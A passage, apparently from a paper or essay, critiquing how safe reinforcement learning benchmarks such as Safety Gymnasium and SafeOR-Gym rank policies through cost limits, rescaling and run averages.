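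With a cost limit, the ranking depends on a number that the benchmark's designers choose. At γ = 0.8, the shortcut ranks first among the four routes if the limit allows a 20% risk, the middle route if the limit is 10%, and the detour if it is lower. Once a policy meets the limit, being even safer does not improve its rank.

Ranking policies by the range of weights for which each is best avoids a fixed limit, but rescaling can hide the size of a risk. If reward and cost are both rescaled to between 0 and 1, the shortcut scores 1 on both and the detour scores 0 on both. Each is then best for half of the weights, and would still be if the shortcut's risk were 1% or 50%, provided it kept the higher reward. *SafeOR-Gym* acknowledges that its rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high rewards.

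All these rankings use averages over runs. In Safety Gymnasium, an agent can touch a hazard and carry on, so its cost can build up within a run. An average cost of 20 might mean 20 in every run, or 200 in one run out of ten and zero in the rest. Either way, the agent would count as safe under a limit of 25.

The averages also don't show when runs succeed. Tomilin and colleagues report undiscounted reward and cost, averaged over 128 test runs. With a reward of 1 for the goal and a cost of 1 for the hazard, the middle route and the coin toss would both average 0.9 reward and 0.1 cost. Recording when each run reached the goal or the hazard would be enough to tell them apart, since 128 runs can easily distinguish a 90% chance of success by step 5 from a 40% chance.
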